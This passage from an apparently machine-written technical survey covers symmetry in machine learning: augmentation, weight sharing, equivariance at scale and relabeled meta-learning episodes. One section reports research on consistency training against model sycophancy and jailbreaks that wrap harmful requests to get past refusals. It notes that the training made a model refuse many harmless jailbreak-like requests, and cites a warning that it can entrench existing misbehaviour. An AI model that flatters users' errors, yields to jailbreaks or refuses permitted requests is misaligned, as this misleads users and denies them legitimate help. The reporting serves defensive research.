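Both analyses use inputs that vary continuously and a similarity measure fixed in advance. Some very wide networks behave almost as if their similarity measure were fixed, but networks that develop new internal features during training do not, so for them n × |G| is at most a guide.

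### A few random transformations can be enough

Training runs visit only a tiny part of a large group. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026), in *Data Augmentation*, used Fourier analysis on groups to work out what this costs. They study estimators that build a function from r fixed components and estimate the size of each component as an average over the data. Let r_inv be the number of independent invariant functions that the components can form, and let S be a set of transformations drawn at random from the group and applied to every example. Leaving out constants, the expected excess error is

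r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

The first term is the error that remains after augmentation with the whole group. The second comes from the non-invariant components, which cancel completely when averaged over the whole group but only partly over a random sample. Once |S| reaches about r/r_inv, the second term is no larger than the first, and further transformations barely help. The size of the group doesn't appear in the formula. With ten inputs and a linear function, r/r_inv is ten, so about ten random permutations bring the error to within a constant factor of what all 3,628,800 would give.

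That is an average over random draws of S. A single set that works for every target in the class must be larger by a logarithmic factor.

Exact invariance requires averaging over far more transformations. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if a function class is rich enough to contain every kind of variation the group can produce, averaging over any set smaller than the full group leaves some function in the class not quite invariant. Linear functions of ten inputs are not that rich, so ten cyclic shifts were enough for them. The theorem applies to averaging a given estimator over transformations, so it doesn't rule out building the symmetry into the model directly.

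Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Sparse Data Augmentation for Optimization with Provable Guarantees*, show that training can reuse one small set of transformations. They assume that the loss changes smoothly with the weights and that its gradients, as functions of the input, belong to a suitably bounded class. A fixed random set of about log|G|/ε² transformations is then enough, with high probability, to find weights where the gradient of the fully augmented loss is no larger than ε. The standard guarantee for drawing new transformations at every step requires about 1/ε⁴ draws.

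The fixed set reduces the number of transformations drawn, but not the computation. Training must apply the whole set at each of about 1/ε² steps, for a total of about log|G|/ε⁴ transformed gradients per example. This is worthwhile when valid transformations are hard to find. Random renamings are very easy to generate, so there is little reason to stop drawing new ones. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a small loss, since training can stall at a poor solution.

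The method was tested on adding six numbers, which have the same sum in all 720 orderings. The training inputs were always sorted from smallest to largest, and the test covered every ordering. Going from 4 fixed permutations to 16 improved the results a lot, and going from 16 to 64 improved them less. With 64, the test error was close to that of training on all 720.

### What this means for renaming

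With n names, the group has n! members, or about 4 × 10²⁶ for the 26 letters of the alphabet. No training run could cover them all, but an example with five different letters has only 7,893,600 distinct versions, because renaming the other 21 letters doesn't change it.

The formula of Tahmasebi and colleagues shows how many renamings a model might need. The least structured learner possible is a table with a separate entry for every string of letters. If all strings are equally likely, r for this learner is the number of strings, and r_inv, the number of independent invariant functions, is the number of orbits. Each orbit corresponds to a pattern of which positions hold the same letter.

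| Letters in the string | Strings (r) | Orbits (r_inv) | Random renamings needed, roughly (r/r_inv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 676 | 2 | 338 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 5 | 3,500 |
| 5 | 11,881,376 | 52 | 228,000 |

For the same/different task, a few hundred renamings reduce the expected error nearly as much as all 4 × 10²⁶ do. The number needed rises steeply with the length of the string, so "a small random set" can be small only compared with n!. A network that shares what it learns between strings may need far fewer renamings than a table does.

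The table also shows that renaming reduces what must be learned by far less than a factor of 26!. Knowing the symmetry reduces its 676 unknown entries to two, a factor of 338. Exact invariance requires the most averaging the theorem allows when an example can contain all n names in any order and the model can distinguish every ordering. The average must then include all n! renamings. A network trained with random renaming may therefore still react to particular names, even when its average error is as low as the symmetry can make it.

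### Errors that averaging leaves in place

These theorems compare errors on one distribution of inputs, so a lower error doesn't prove that a network has learned the intended rule. In the first table, averaging gives CC a score of 0.6, which correctly classifies it as "same". Most of that score comes from what the model memorized about AA and BB, and without averaging the model still gives CC only 0.3. The averaged predictor is perfectly invariant even though it never compares the two letters.

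Tahmasebi and Weber's experiment uses sorted numbers. A model trained without augmentation can fit sorted inputs without learning anything reliable about other orderings, and testing it on more sorted inputs would not reveal this failure.

Averaging corrects none of the errors from shortcuts that ignore names, such as choosing the most frequent marker in the CNN stories. That rule is already equivariant, so its remainder is zero and averaging leaves it unchanged.

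## Choosing between augmentation and a built-in symmetry

Once an engineer knows which relabelings are admissible, they can put the symmetry into the training data, the loss, the input or the network's weights. The choice determines how exact the symmetry is, how much computation it takes, and how much harm results if the engineer was wrong about the symmetry.

### Augmentation

Augmentation changes only the training data. Each time an example comes up in training, the program applies a random admissible relabeling to it and to any symbols in its answer. Any network can be trained this way, and an engineer who finds a transformation harmful can drop it without redesigning the network. But the network learns the symmetry only approximately, because nothing in its architecture prevents its output from depending on the particular names used.

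Test-time augmentation, which averages the trained network's answers over relabeled copies of each input, can close the remaining gap. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that networks using augmentation only during training never reached a performance target that an equivariant model reached. When they also averaged over the orbit (the full set of relabeled copies) at test time, they matched the equivariant model. That model was an ordinary network averaged over the orbit, so the two methods were then doing the same computation. The match does not extend to networks whose intermediate layers are also equivariant.

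Averaging over networks has a similar effect. According to *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026), an infinite ensemble of networks trained with full augmentation is equivariant in expectation, even if no individual network is.

### A penalty for inconsistent answers

Augmentation needs the right answer to every example. A consistency penalty compares the network's outputs with each other, so it also works on unlabeled examples. The engineer adds a term to the loss:

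total loss = task loss + λ · D(f(πx), πf(x)).

D measures how far the network's answer to the relabeled input is from its relabeled answer to the original input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A network that gives the same answer to every input can have a penalty of zero, so training also needs something else to make the answers correct.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the idea to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The transformation here adds an opinion to the question and renames nothing, but the requirement is the same: the right answer should not change. The method starts from a clean multiple-choice question, such as what 2 + 2 is. A program makes a second version in which the user says they like a wrong option. The model answers the clean question, and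 training then teaches it to give that same answer to the second version. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x),

where the sum runs over the altered prompts x, and y is the answer that the model gave to the clean prompt before this training began. Fixing y in advance matters. If both answers could move, the model could also become consistent by getting worse on the clean question.

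A variant compares the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It penalizes the squared distance between the two prompts' activations over the ending that the prompts share.

Irpan and colleagues measured how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion and how accurately it answered unaltered questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Model | Measure | Before | Trained on answers | Trained on activations |
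|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Avoided the suggestion | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| | MMLU accuracy | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Avoided the suggestion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| | MMLU accuracy | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Avoided the suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| | MMLU accuracy | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The two smaller models improved by 12 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most suggestions, improved much less and lost a little accuracy. Using the model's own answers as targets was important. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

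The same training can teach a model to ignore too much. Irpan and colleagues also used it against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests from a set written to resemble jailbreaks, down from 98.1% to 73.1%.

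The penalty also trains the model to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they came without a wrapper. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that such training can entrench bad behavior that the model already shows on clean prompts.

### Conversion to a canonical form

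A program can also remove the arbitrary names before the network sees them. It numbers the symbols by order of first appearance, runs the network on the numbers, and translates the output back. In the recall task, "u v w u" becomes "1 2 3 1". The network outputs 2, which the program translates to v. The sequence "k m p k" also becomes "1 2 3 1", so the network cannot treat the two differently. The symmetry is exact for any network, and the program runs the network only once, however many relabelings there are.

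However, the numbers still carry information about order, because the label 1 always means "the symbol that came first". If the answer is often the first person a story mentions, the label 1 becomes a surface cue, which random relabeling would have prevented. High numbers occur only in examples with many symbols, so the network gets little training on them. A small edit can also change the whole form. Adding a new symbol at the front of "u v w u" changes the form from "1 2 3 1" to "1 2 3 4 2", which gives every old symbol a new number.

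Three-dimensional shapes present the same problem. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, describe a method that turns every shape to a standard orientation before the network processes it. A nearly perfect sphere with one tiny dent might get an orientation that points at the dent. Moving the dent barely changes the shape, but it can completely change the orientation. They cite proofs that, in general, no continuous way of choosing the orientation exists. They add that choosing the orientation at random turns this method into augmentation. The same is true for names if the program numbers the symbols at random.

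Doing the conversion in ordinary code is safer than relying on the network to learn it. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that receives a scrambled sequence and a description of the scrambling. The paper proves that no number of layers lets it restore the original order if each position can use only earlier positions, as in most language models. Restoring the order requires moving some item from a later position to an earlier one. The task becomes possible without that restriction, or with blank "scratch" tokens after the input. This obstacle doesn't apply to numbering symbols by first appearance, which only requires looking backward.

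### Weight sharing

Take a layer with three inputs and three outputs, one for each of three names. Without constraints it has nine weights, where W_ij is the weight from input j to output i. The layer is equivariant under every renaming only if

W_π(i)π(j) = W_ij for every permutation π.

A permutation can send any name to any other, so the three weights that connect a name to itself must be equal. It can also send any pair of different names to any other such pair, so the remaining six weights must be equal. That leaves two weights, a and b, and the layer computes

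y_i = a · x_i + b · (sum of the other inputs).

With a = 2 and b = 1, the input (1, 0, 3) gives the output (5, 4, 7). Swapping the first two inputs gives (0, 1, 3), and the output becomes (4, 5, 7), which is the old output with the same swap. This works for any a and b, so training can adjust both without breaking the symmetry. Applying the same nonlinear function to every output and stacking layers also preserve the symmetry. Summing the final outputs gives an invariant answer.

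With 26 names, the number of weights falls from 676 to two. Practical networks attach a list of features to each name, so a and b become matrices with many weights each.

A transformer without position information has a similar symmetry for token order. Reordering its input tokens reorders its outputs in the same way. The model is not equivariant to renaming tokens, because each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector.

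Smaller groups leave more weights free. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built an image network that is equivariant to quarter-turns. It keeps four versions of its features, one for each orientation, and combines them by

y_r = Σ_s W_(s−r) x_s,

where r and s number the orientations from 0 to 3 and the subtraction wraps around after 3. The weights depend only on the angle between two orientations, so four blocks of weights do the work of sixteen.

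### Does the advantage last at scale?

The main argument against building in a symmetry is that a large enough network can learn it from data. Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues more generally that hand-built knowledge helps at first, but that general methods using more computation eventually outperform it. Equivariant layers also tend to run slowly on hardware designed for large matrix multiplications, and engineers often find them harder to train.

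AlphaFold is the best-known example of a model that dropped a built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had rotational symmetry in its architecture. AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to other molecules and dropped the symmetry. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, its developers found that they didn't need it and left it out to simplify the design. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names several other molecular models that rely on learned symmetry, including Zatom-1 and TABASCO. These systems show that a model can do very well without built-in symmetry, but not that including it would have made them worse, since AlphaFold 3 also differs from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways.

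In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two kinds of transformer to predict how rigid objects move and collide, one standard and one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. They trained both with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, using a range of model sizes at each budget.

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. The fitted curves give a ratio of 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest, but their slopes do not differ reliably. At those slopes, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. It may not need 13 times as long to train, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training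 time. Their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so most of the advantage could disappear in practice until somebody optimizes the code.

When the networks went over a small dataset thousands of times, augmentation closed the gap in how much data each model needed, and the standard transformer did as well as the equivariant one. When they saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer was still ahead.

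Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in symmetry grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss fell roughly as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation and γ depends on the architecture.

| Network | Treatment of rotations | γ | Loss left after a tenfold increase in computation |
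|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Built in, with vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, with distances and angles | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Built in, with more complex geometric features | 0.40 | 40% |

The last three networks all have the symmetry, yet they differ from each other far more than EGNN differs from the unconstrained network. Within eSEN, more complex features also improved γ. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how richly a network can describe geometry. Equivariant designs make a rich description possible but do not guarantee it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025), the equivariant EquiformerV2 improved much faster with additional data than a plain transformer, with exponents of 0.242 and 0.052 respectively, but the two networks differ in more than symmetry, so symmetry may not explain the whole gap.

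Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the symmetry to the unconstrained network. They added a loss on five rotated copies of each molecule, with the answers rotated to match, which is close to ordinary augmentation. This took six times as much computation per example and didn't change γ. Averaging over rotations at test time lowered the loss by a constant factor but didn't change γ either. When they trained for 100 passes on 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting, but the gap between the unconstrained network and eSEN kept widening as computation increased.

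How an engineer teaches the symmetry may matter too. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a transformer that learns to make its internal representations equivariant. Its predictions became more accurate as those representations became more equivariant. A version that used only augmentation got worse as the network grew. All the models were trained on a fixed number of examples, so the larger ones may have needed longer training.

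Hölzl and colleagues found the opposite trend with scale for photographs and other images. They compared their quarter-turn equivariant network with the standard ConvNeXt on nine datasets of about 3,300 to 262,000 images. Trained from scratch, the equivariant network was 10.26 percentage points more accurate on average, with a sixth of the parameters. Its lead shrank by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in data, and at that rate it would disappear at about 267,000 images. When both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, the equivariant one was 2.84 points less accurate.

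The studies partly measure different things. Brehmer and colleagues compare losses as ratios, and if the ratio stays constant, the difference shrinks as both losses approach zero. Hölzl and colleagues compare accuracy in percentage points, so the gap has to shrink as both networks approach 100%. The tasks also differ. A molecule's energy is exactly the same in every orientation, while photographs are usually upright, so an unconstrained network can learn to use their orientation.

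Lippmann and Hamprecht consider the evidence contradictory and advise against a general rule favoring either method. They cite work in which built-in symmetry improved faster with additional data but augmentation was more accurate on small datasets, the reverse of what Hölzl and colleagues found. Built-in symmetry has done better in most of the controlled comparisons, but the largest used a tiny fraction of the computation used to train a leading language model.

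### What plain transformers learn from a few copies

Augmentation teaches some symmetries better than others. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer (two blocks, each with one attention head) to classify objects given as sets of points in space, and varied the number of transformed copies of each object in the training data. The model learned to ignore shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching and shearing, were the hardest, and accuracy on them stayed lower even with many copies.

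The structure of attention explains much of this order. The attention score between two points is x_i^T B x_j, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' lengths and the angle between them, which change under stretching but not under rotation. To handle shifts, the trained transformer concentrated its attention on one landmark point and in effect subtracted it from the others. These solutions also worked for larger shifts and scalings than any in training.

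The study did not test renaming, but its explanation suggests that augmentation works best when the network already has an operation that the transformation leaves unchanged, so that training only has to select that operation.

A learned symmetry is also less exact than a built-in one. Wang (2026) tested this in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. Small networks, run on a laptop, had to predict how a scene would change after an action. The equivariant network's symmetry error after training was about 10^−6, and its prediction error was the same in every orientation. A network trained with rotations from the whole group made errors 1.06 to 1.46 times as large in its worst orientations as in its usual ones. Without augmentation, the typical factor was between 13 and 25.

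The equivariant network's error is provably constant, so testing whether it stays constant mainly checks the code. A constant error may not be small, however. In one three-dimensional test, it was 43% of the error from predicting no change.

### Colors in puzzles and classes in tables

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The colors are mostly arbitrary. If black stays fixed as the background, the other nine colors can be permuted in 362,880 ways.

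*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) uses augmentation to train the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. The model trains on about 1,000 versions of each ARC-AGI puzzle, with permuted colors and rotated, reflected or shifted grids. At test time it solves many versions of a puzzle, reverses the changes in each answer and picks the most common result. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

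*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) built the color symmetry into CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. CompressARC starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model scored higher, but it had learned from hundreds of other puzzles, so the difference is not evidence against weight sharing. CompressARC shows that a network with the right symmetries can sometimes find a rule from three or four examples. Large language models have since scored far higher than either system.

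Class labels in tables allow a closer comparison. TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a transformer whose single input combines a whole table of labeled rows with the rows to classify. It represents each class as an arbitrary number, but renumbering the classes can change its predictions, so it averages them over several shuffled numberings. Ten classes can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways, far too many to average over exactly.

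*EquiTabPFN* (Arbel, Salinas and Hutter, 2025) builds the symmetry into a similar model. Averaging removes the error caused by the numbering, which the paper calls the "equivariance gap". The model needs no shuffling, and it can handle more classes than it was trained on because the shared weights apply to any number of them. On tables with that many classes, it matched or beat existing methods with less computation.

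### Which method fits which problem

Weight sharing is worth trying first when there are a few thousand labeled examples and no suitable pretrained model. The results of Hölzl and colleagues support it most clearly in that range. If a good pretrained model exists, changing its architecture usually means training it again, which can outweigh the benefit of the symmetry. Augmentation and consistency penalties can both improve an existing model. The penalty is the better choice when labels are scarce but the model already answers the clean version well.

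**Computation.** Augmentation helps most when training repeats the same examples many times. If each example appears only once, weight sharing is more likely to help, but training time is a better basis for comparing the methods than operation counts. Test-time averaging multiplies the computation needed for every answer, which matters for a model with many users.

**Group size.** Four quarter-turns are few enough to average over exactly. Networks that keep a separate copy of their features for every transformation, like that of Hölzl and colleagues, also work well for small groups but become impossible for the n! renamings of n symbols. The two-weight layer avoids this problem because it never lists the permutations. Converting inputs to a canonical form is also exact and takes little compute for renaming, as long as every permutation is allowed. If the relabelings must preserve a relation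 between the symbols, finding the canonical form can be much harder.

A built-in symmetry suits problems where a mathematical or physical law guarantees that symmetry. When the symmetry is uncertain, augmentation and penalties are easier to correct, since the engineer can remove a transformation or lower the penalty's weight λ. A network can also keep the symmetry in its early layers and leave the last layer unconstrained. Hölzl and colleagues did this by letting the final layer weight the four orientations separately, and accuracy was 4.97 points higher than with an invariant final layer. The largest gain over the standard network, 27.87 points, came on a dataset of aircraft photographs, which had the strongest preferred orientation of the nine datasets.

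## Redrawing labels and word meanings in every training episode

Kapl and colleagues reassigned the labels of handwritten characters in every episode, so their networks had to learn each label from the examples shown with the query. The procedure also works for other tasks, and for input words as well as labels.

### The procedure

For each episode, a program does four things:

1. It draws a task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.
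2. It draws a fresh one-to-one assignment of labels to the task's classes.
3. It writes a few labeled examples and an unlabeled query, using that assignment throughout.
4. It adjusts the network's weights according to the network's answer to the query.

Suppose that the labels are "foo" and "bar". The same three reviews can then produce two episodes:

| Review | First assignment | Second assignment |
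|---|---|---|
| Example: "dull and slow" | foo | bar |
| Example: "a delight" | bar | foo |
| Query: "warm and funny" | bar | foo |

A network that ignores the examples gives the same output in both episodes. If it gives "bar" a probability of p, its average loss over the two assignments is

−½ [log p + log(1 − p)].

This is smallest at p = ½, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. With k labels, the minimum is log k. A network can bring the loss close to zero by using the examples, so training pushes the weights toward using them.

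To do that, the network still needs knowledge stored in its weights, such as that "warm and funny" resembles "a delight" more than it resembles "dull and slow".

The loss covers only the query because nothing could predict the label of the first example in each class.

### Shuffled labels and the memorization problem

Santoro and colleagues used this approach for images in 2016 to train a memory-augmented network, which can write to and read from a separate store while it processes a sequence. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (2016) describes episodes of the same kind. A program picks some Omniglot characters, rotates and stretches them, and gives each a random label. The network has to name one image at a time, and it receives the correct label with the next image. It can only guess when a character first appears, but after that it can look up what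 it stored.

In *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020), Yin, Tucker and colleagues described what happens without such shuffling. If one function gives the right answer in every training task, a network can learn that function and ignore the examples. It then can't adapt to a new task. They called this the memorization problem. In one of their tasks, a network must estimate how far an object has turned from a reference position, which only the examples reveal. But each training object always has the same reference position, so the network can memorize it. Angles can't be shuffled like class names, so Yin and colleagues penalized the network for storing information about the training tasks in its weights.

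### Languages that change with every episode

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) redrew the meanings of input words as well. They were responding to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", a property philosophers call systematicity, and that neural networks do not explain it.

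In Lake and Baroni's training, every episode has its own small language, with four words for colors and three function words. In one language, "dax" means red, "lug" means blue, and "fep" repeats the preceding color three times, so "dax fep" means red red red. "Kiki" swaps whatever is on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue red. The network receives up to 14 phrases with their translations and must translate new phrases. In the next episode, "dax" might mean green or might be a function word. The program also draws new function rules at random for each episode.

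Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes. They then tested it on a language that matched none of the training languages, however the words and colors were renamed. They gave the same test to 25 people, who had 14 phrases to study and 10 to translate.

People answered 80.7% of the questions correctly, and the network's sampled answers were right 82.4% of the time. When the answer was longer than any in the study phrases, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni trained the network to imitate people. For about 20% of queries, they replaced the right answer with a typical human mistake, and they chose that share to fit human accuracy. A stronger result is that the network from the best training run made no errors when it gave its most probable answer. The same kind of transformer, trained only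 on the 14 study phrases, got every test phrase wrong in all ten runs.

Lake and Baroni also applied the idea to two existing tests. In SCAN, a model must turn an instruction such as "walk twice" into a sequence of actions, and in COGS it must turn an English sentence into its logical form. For SCAN, they permuted the six actions in each episode and, separately, six input words such as "jump" and "left". Words such as "twice" and "and" kept their meanings. For COGS, they permuted words only within classes, such as a class of 406 common nouns. Lake and Baroni had sorted the vocabulary by hand into what Işık and Li call interchangeable and fixed tokens.

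| Test | Error with ordinary training | Error with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: using "jump" in phrases after seeing it alone | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN: new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN: new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS: new words and new uses of words | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The method failed on every question that required outputs longer than those in SCAN's training set, and on every question in three COGS tests with new sentence structures. Relabeling symmetry doesn't help with these, because renaming can't make a sentence longer.

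### How much of the rule does the network learn?

Critics replied that the small artificial languages were a weaker test than they seemed. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, compared the training episodes with the 200 that Lake and Baroni had set aside for validation. Ignoring the names, they found that 179 of the 200 used a combination of function rules that also occurred in training. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the model, reached 95.2% on the validation episodes, and counted 178 that shared a combination with training.

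This weakens the claim that the network learns new rules from examples. It matters less for relabeling, since a test of relabeling needs an old set of rules under new names. Some episodes still went much worse than the average. In the worst one, Lake and Baroni's published model got only 41% of the answers right, partly because it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "three times".

The particular names still affect the model's answers, which is a more direct problem for relabeling. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the version of the model that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They tried 100 random phrases in the test language, each with every assignment of words to colors. The model was right under every assignment for 51 phrases, under only some for 24, and under none for 25.

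For one of these phrases, they also varied which color the study examples never combined with a function word. Accuracy was 62% when that color was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the order of the study examples raised accuracy to 73% for green and 41% for yellow, but a large gap remained.

Such gaps are less surprising given the number of possible languages. With eight words and six colors, there are 336 ways to choose the words for three different function rules, five ways to choose four color words from the remaining five, and 360 ways to give those four words different colors. A single set of function rules can therefore appear under 604,800 assignments. The 100,000 training episodes can't cover all the assignments for even one set of rules, so the network learns the symmetry only approximately, as with other kinds of augmentation.

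The network also has trouble applying rules in combination. Willkomm and colleagues put two familiar function words in one language: f, which reverses its arguments, and g, which keeps them in order. The study examples showed each function and both ways of combining two of them. The transformer then had to apply f, g and f in one phrase. The order of the language's rules determines how such phrases are grouped, and when f came first, the transformer got none of them right. When it was given the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it answered both correctly 98.8% of the time. Most of its wrong answers matched what it would have given if all three functions had been f.

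Lake and Baroni had already said that their method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes. Irie and Lake (2024) accept the same limit in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, a general defense of the approach. They argue that networks used to fail at such tasks because ordinary training neither rewarded the skill nor let them practice it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* provides some independent support. Its network practiced on many tasks and then handled combinations of colors and animals missing from its study examples.

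This reply applies to some of the failures. Training included only rules with outputs of two to eight symbols, and Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model could not learn to repeat a color once or nine times. The reply does not apply to the effect of color or the failure to combine f and g, because those phrases use lengths and kinds of rule that appeared in training. Nobody has yet tested people on these harder phrases, so we don't know how the model compares with humans on them.

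Willkomm and colleagues also found that the transformer got 95% right when a new rule combined parts that had each occurred in training. When the rule changed something that had been the same in every training language, such as the position of the function word, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45% for the two networks they tested. They conclude that the network puts new symbols into structures it learned in training. Episodes can therefore teach a network to handle new names for old structures without teaching it to work out new ones.

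### Symbol tuning

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) applied redrawn labels to large language models in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. A large language model has already learned what "positive" and "negative" mean, so it can often classify inputs without using the examples in the prompt. Wei and colleagues removed the task instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to infer the task from the examples.

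The researchers used 22 public datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. Each prompt contained two to ten examples per class, and a program drew the labels from about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and English words. They trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM, a family of models that had already learned to follow instructions. Three had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the fourth was another 62-billion-parameter model with longer initial training. They tested the models on 11 other datasets, using labels that had not appeared in the tuning.

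The table gives average accuracy before and after tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| Model | Natural labels, with instructions | Natural labels, no instructions | Arbitrary labels, with instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 62B, longer training | 77.3 → 78.9 | 70.3 → 74.5 | 56.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 62.1 |
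| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

With instructions present, the smallest model gained 15.8 points on arbitrary labels and lost 6.3 points on natural ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat all labels as arbitrary, even when their meaning would have helped. The larger models gained on both kinds of label, but their gains of one or two points on natural labels mean little because the 11 datasets had only 704 test questions in total.

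A harder test swapped the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive", and the model had to answer with the swapped labels. Before tuning, the four models scored between 21% and 27%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because they mostly kept to the usual meanings. Afterward they scored between 53% and 62%. Wei and colleagues describe these average scores as not significantly better than guessing, although the models did follow the swapped labels on some datasets. Tuning mostly stopped the models from relying on the usual meanings but did not make them reliably adopt the new ones.

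Two control experiments support the explanation that the models learned to use the examples. In the first, models trained for the same number of extra steps on ordinary instructions improved much less on arbitrary labels and almost not at all on flipped ones. In the second, a program drew a new symbol for every example, so the same class had different labels within one prompt. Models trained this way did no better on arbitrary labels than untuned models, and often did worse.

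Symbol tuning also helped with tasks that have no class labels, such as working out from four examples that the rule is to remove the last number in a list. Accuracy on a set of such list problems rose by 18.2 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

### Choices that affect the result

The number of different training tasks can decide whether a network memorizes those tasks or learns to use the examples it is given. In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues made many tasks out of one set of images by mixing the pixels and permuting the labels differently for each task. Transformers trained on few tasks memorized them, while those trained on enough tasks could learn new ones from examples. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found a threshold number of tasks for linear regression. A transformer trained on fewer tasks treated every new problem as if it were one of the training problems, but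 once the number of tasks passed the threshold, it solved new problems about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. A 2024 study by He and colleagues found a similar change in modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders. These thresholds come from small, artificial problems, so engineers can't apply the numbers to other tasks.

Redrawing labels easily makes more tasks from one dataset, but the underlying problem to solve is the same in all of them. When Wei and colleagues tuned models on only one or two datasets, accuracy rose on arbitrary labels and fell on natural ones. Adding datasets generally improved the results, though the last additions helped slightly less.

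The number of symbols mattered less. Wei and colleagues varied it from 10 to 10,000 in each of their three categories, and larger sets helped slightly, mainly in the smallest model. Whether a network can handle symbols missing from its training is a separate problem.

The kind of symbol made a bigger difference. With flipped labels, the smallest model scored 54.8% after tuning on English words alone, but only 33.3% after tuning on integers alone. The two 62B models showed the same pattern. Apparently, learning that "7" can mean anything teaches a model little about ignoring the usual meaning of "positive". But tuning on integers raised the smallest model's accuracy on natural labels with instructions from 63.9% to 66.9%, while tuning on words lowered it to 60.6%. The better choice for a small model therefore depends on whether its users need it to override ordinary meanings.

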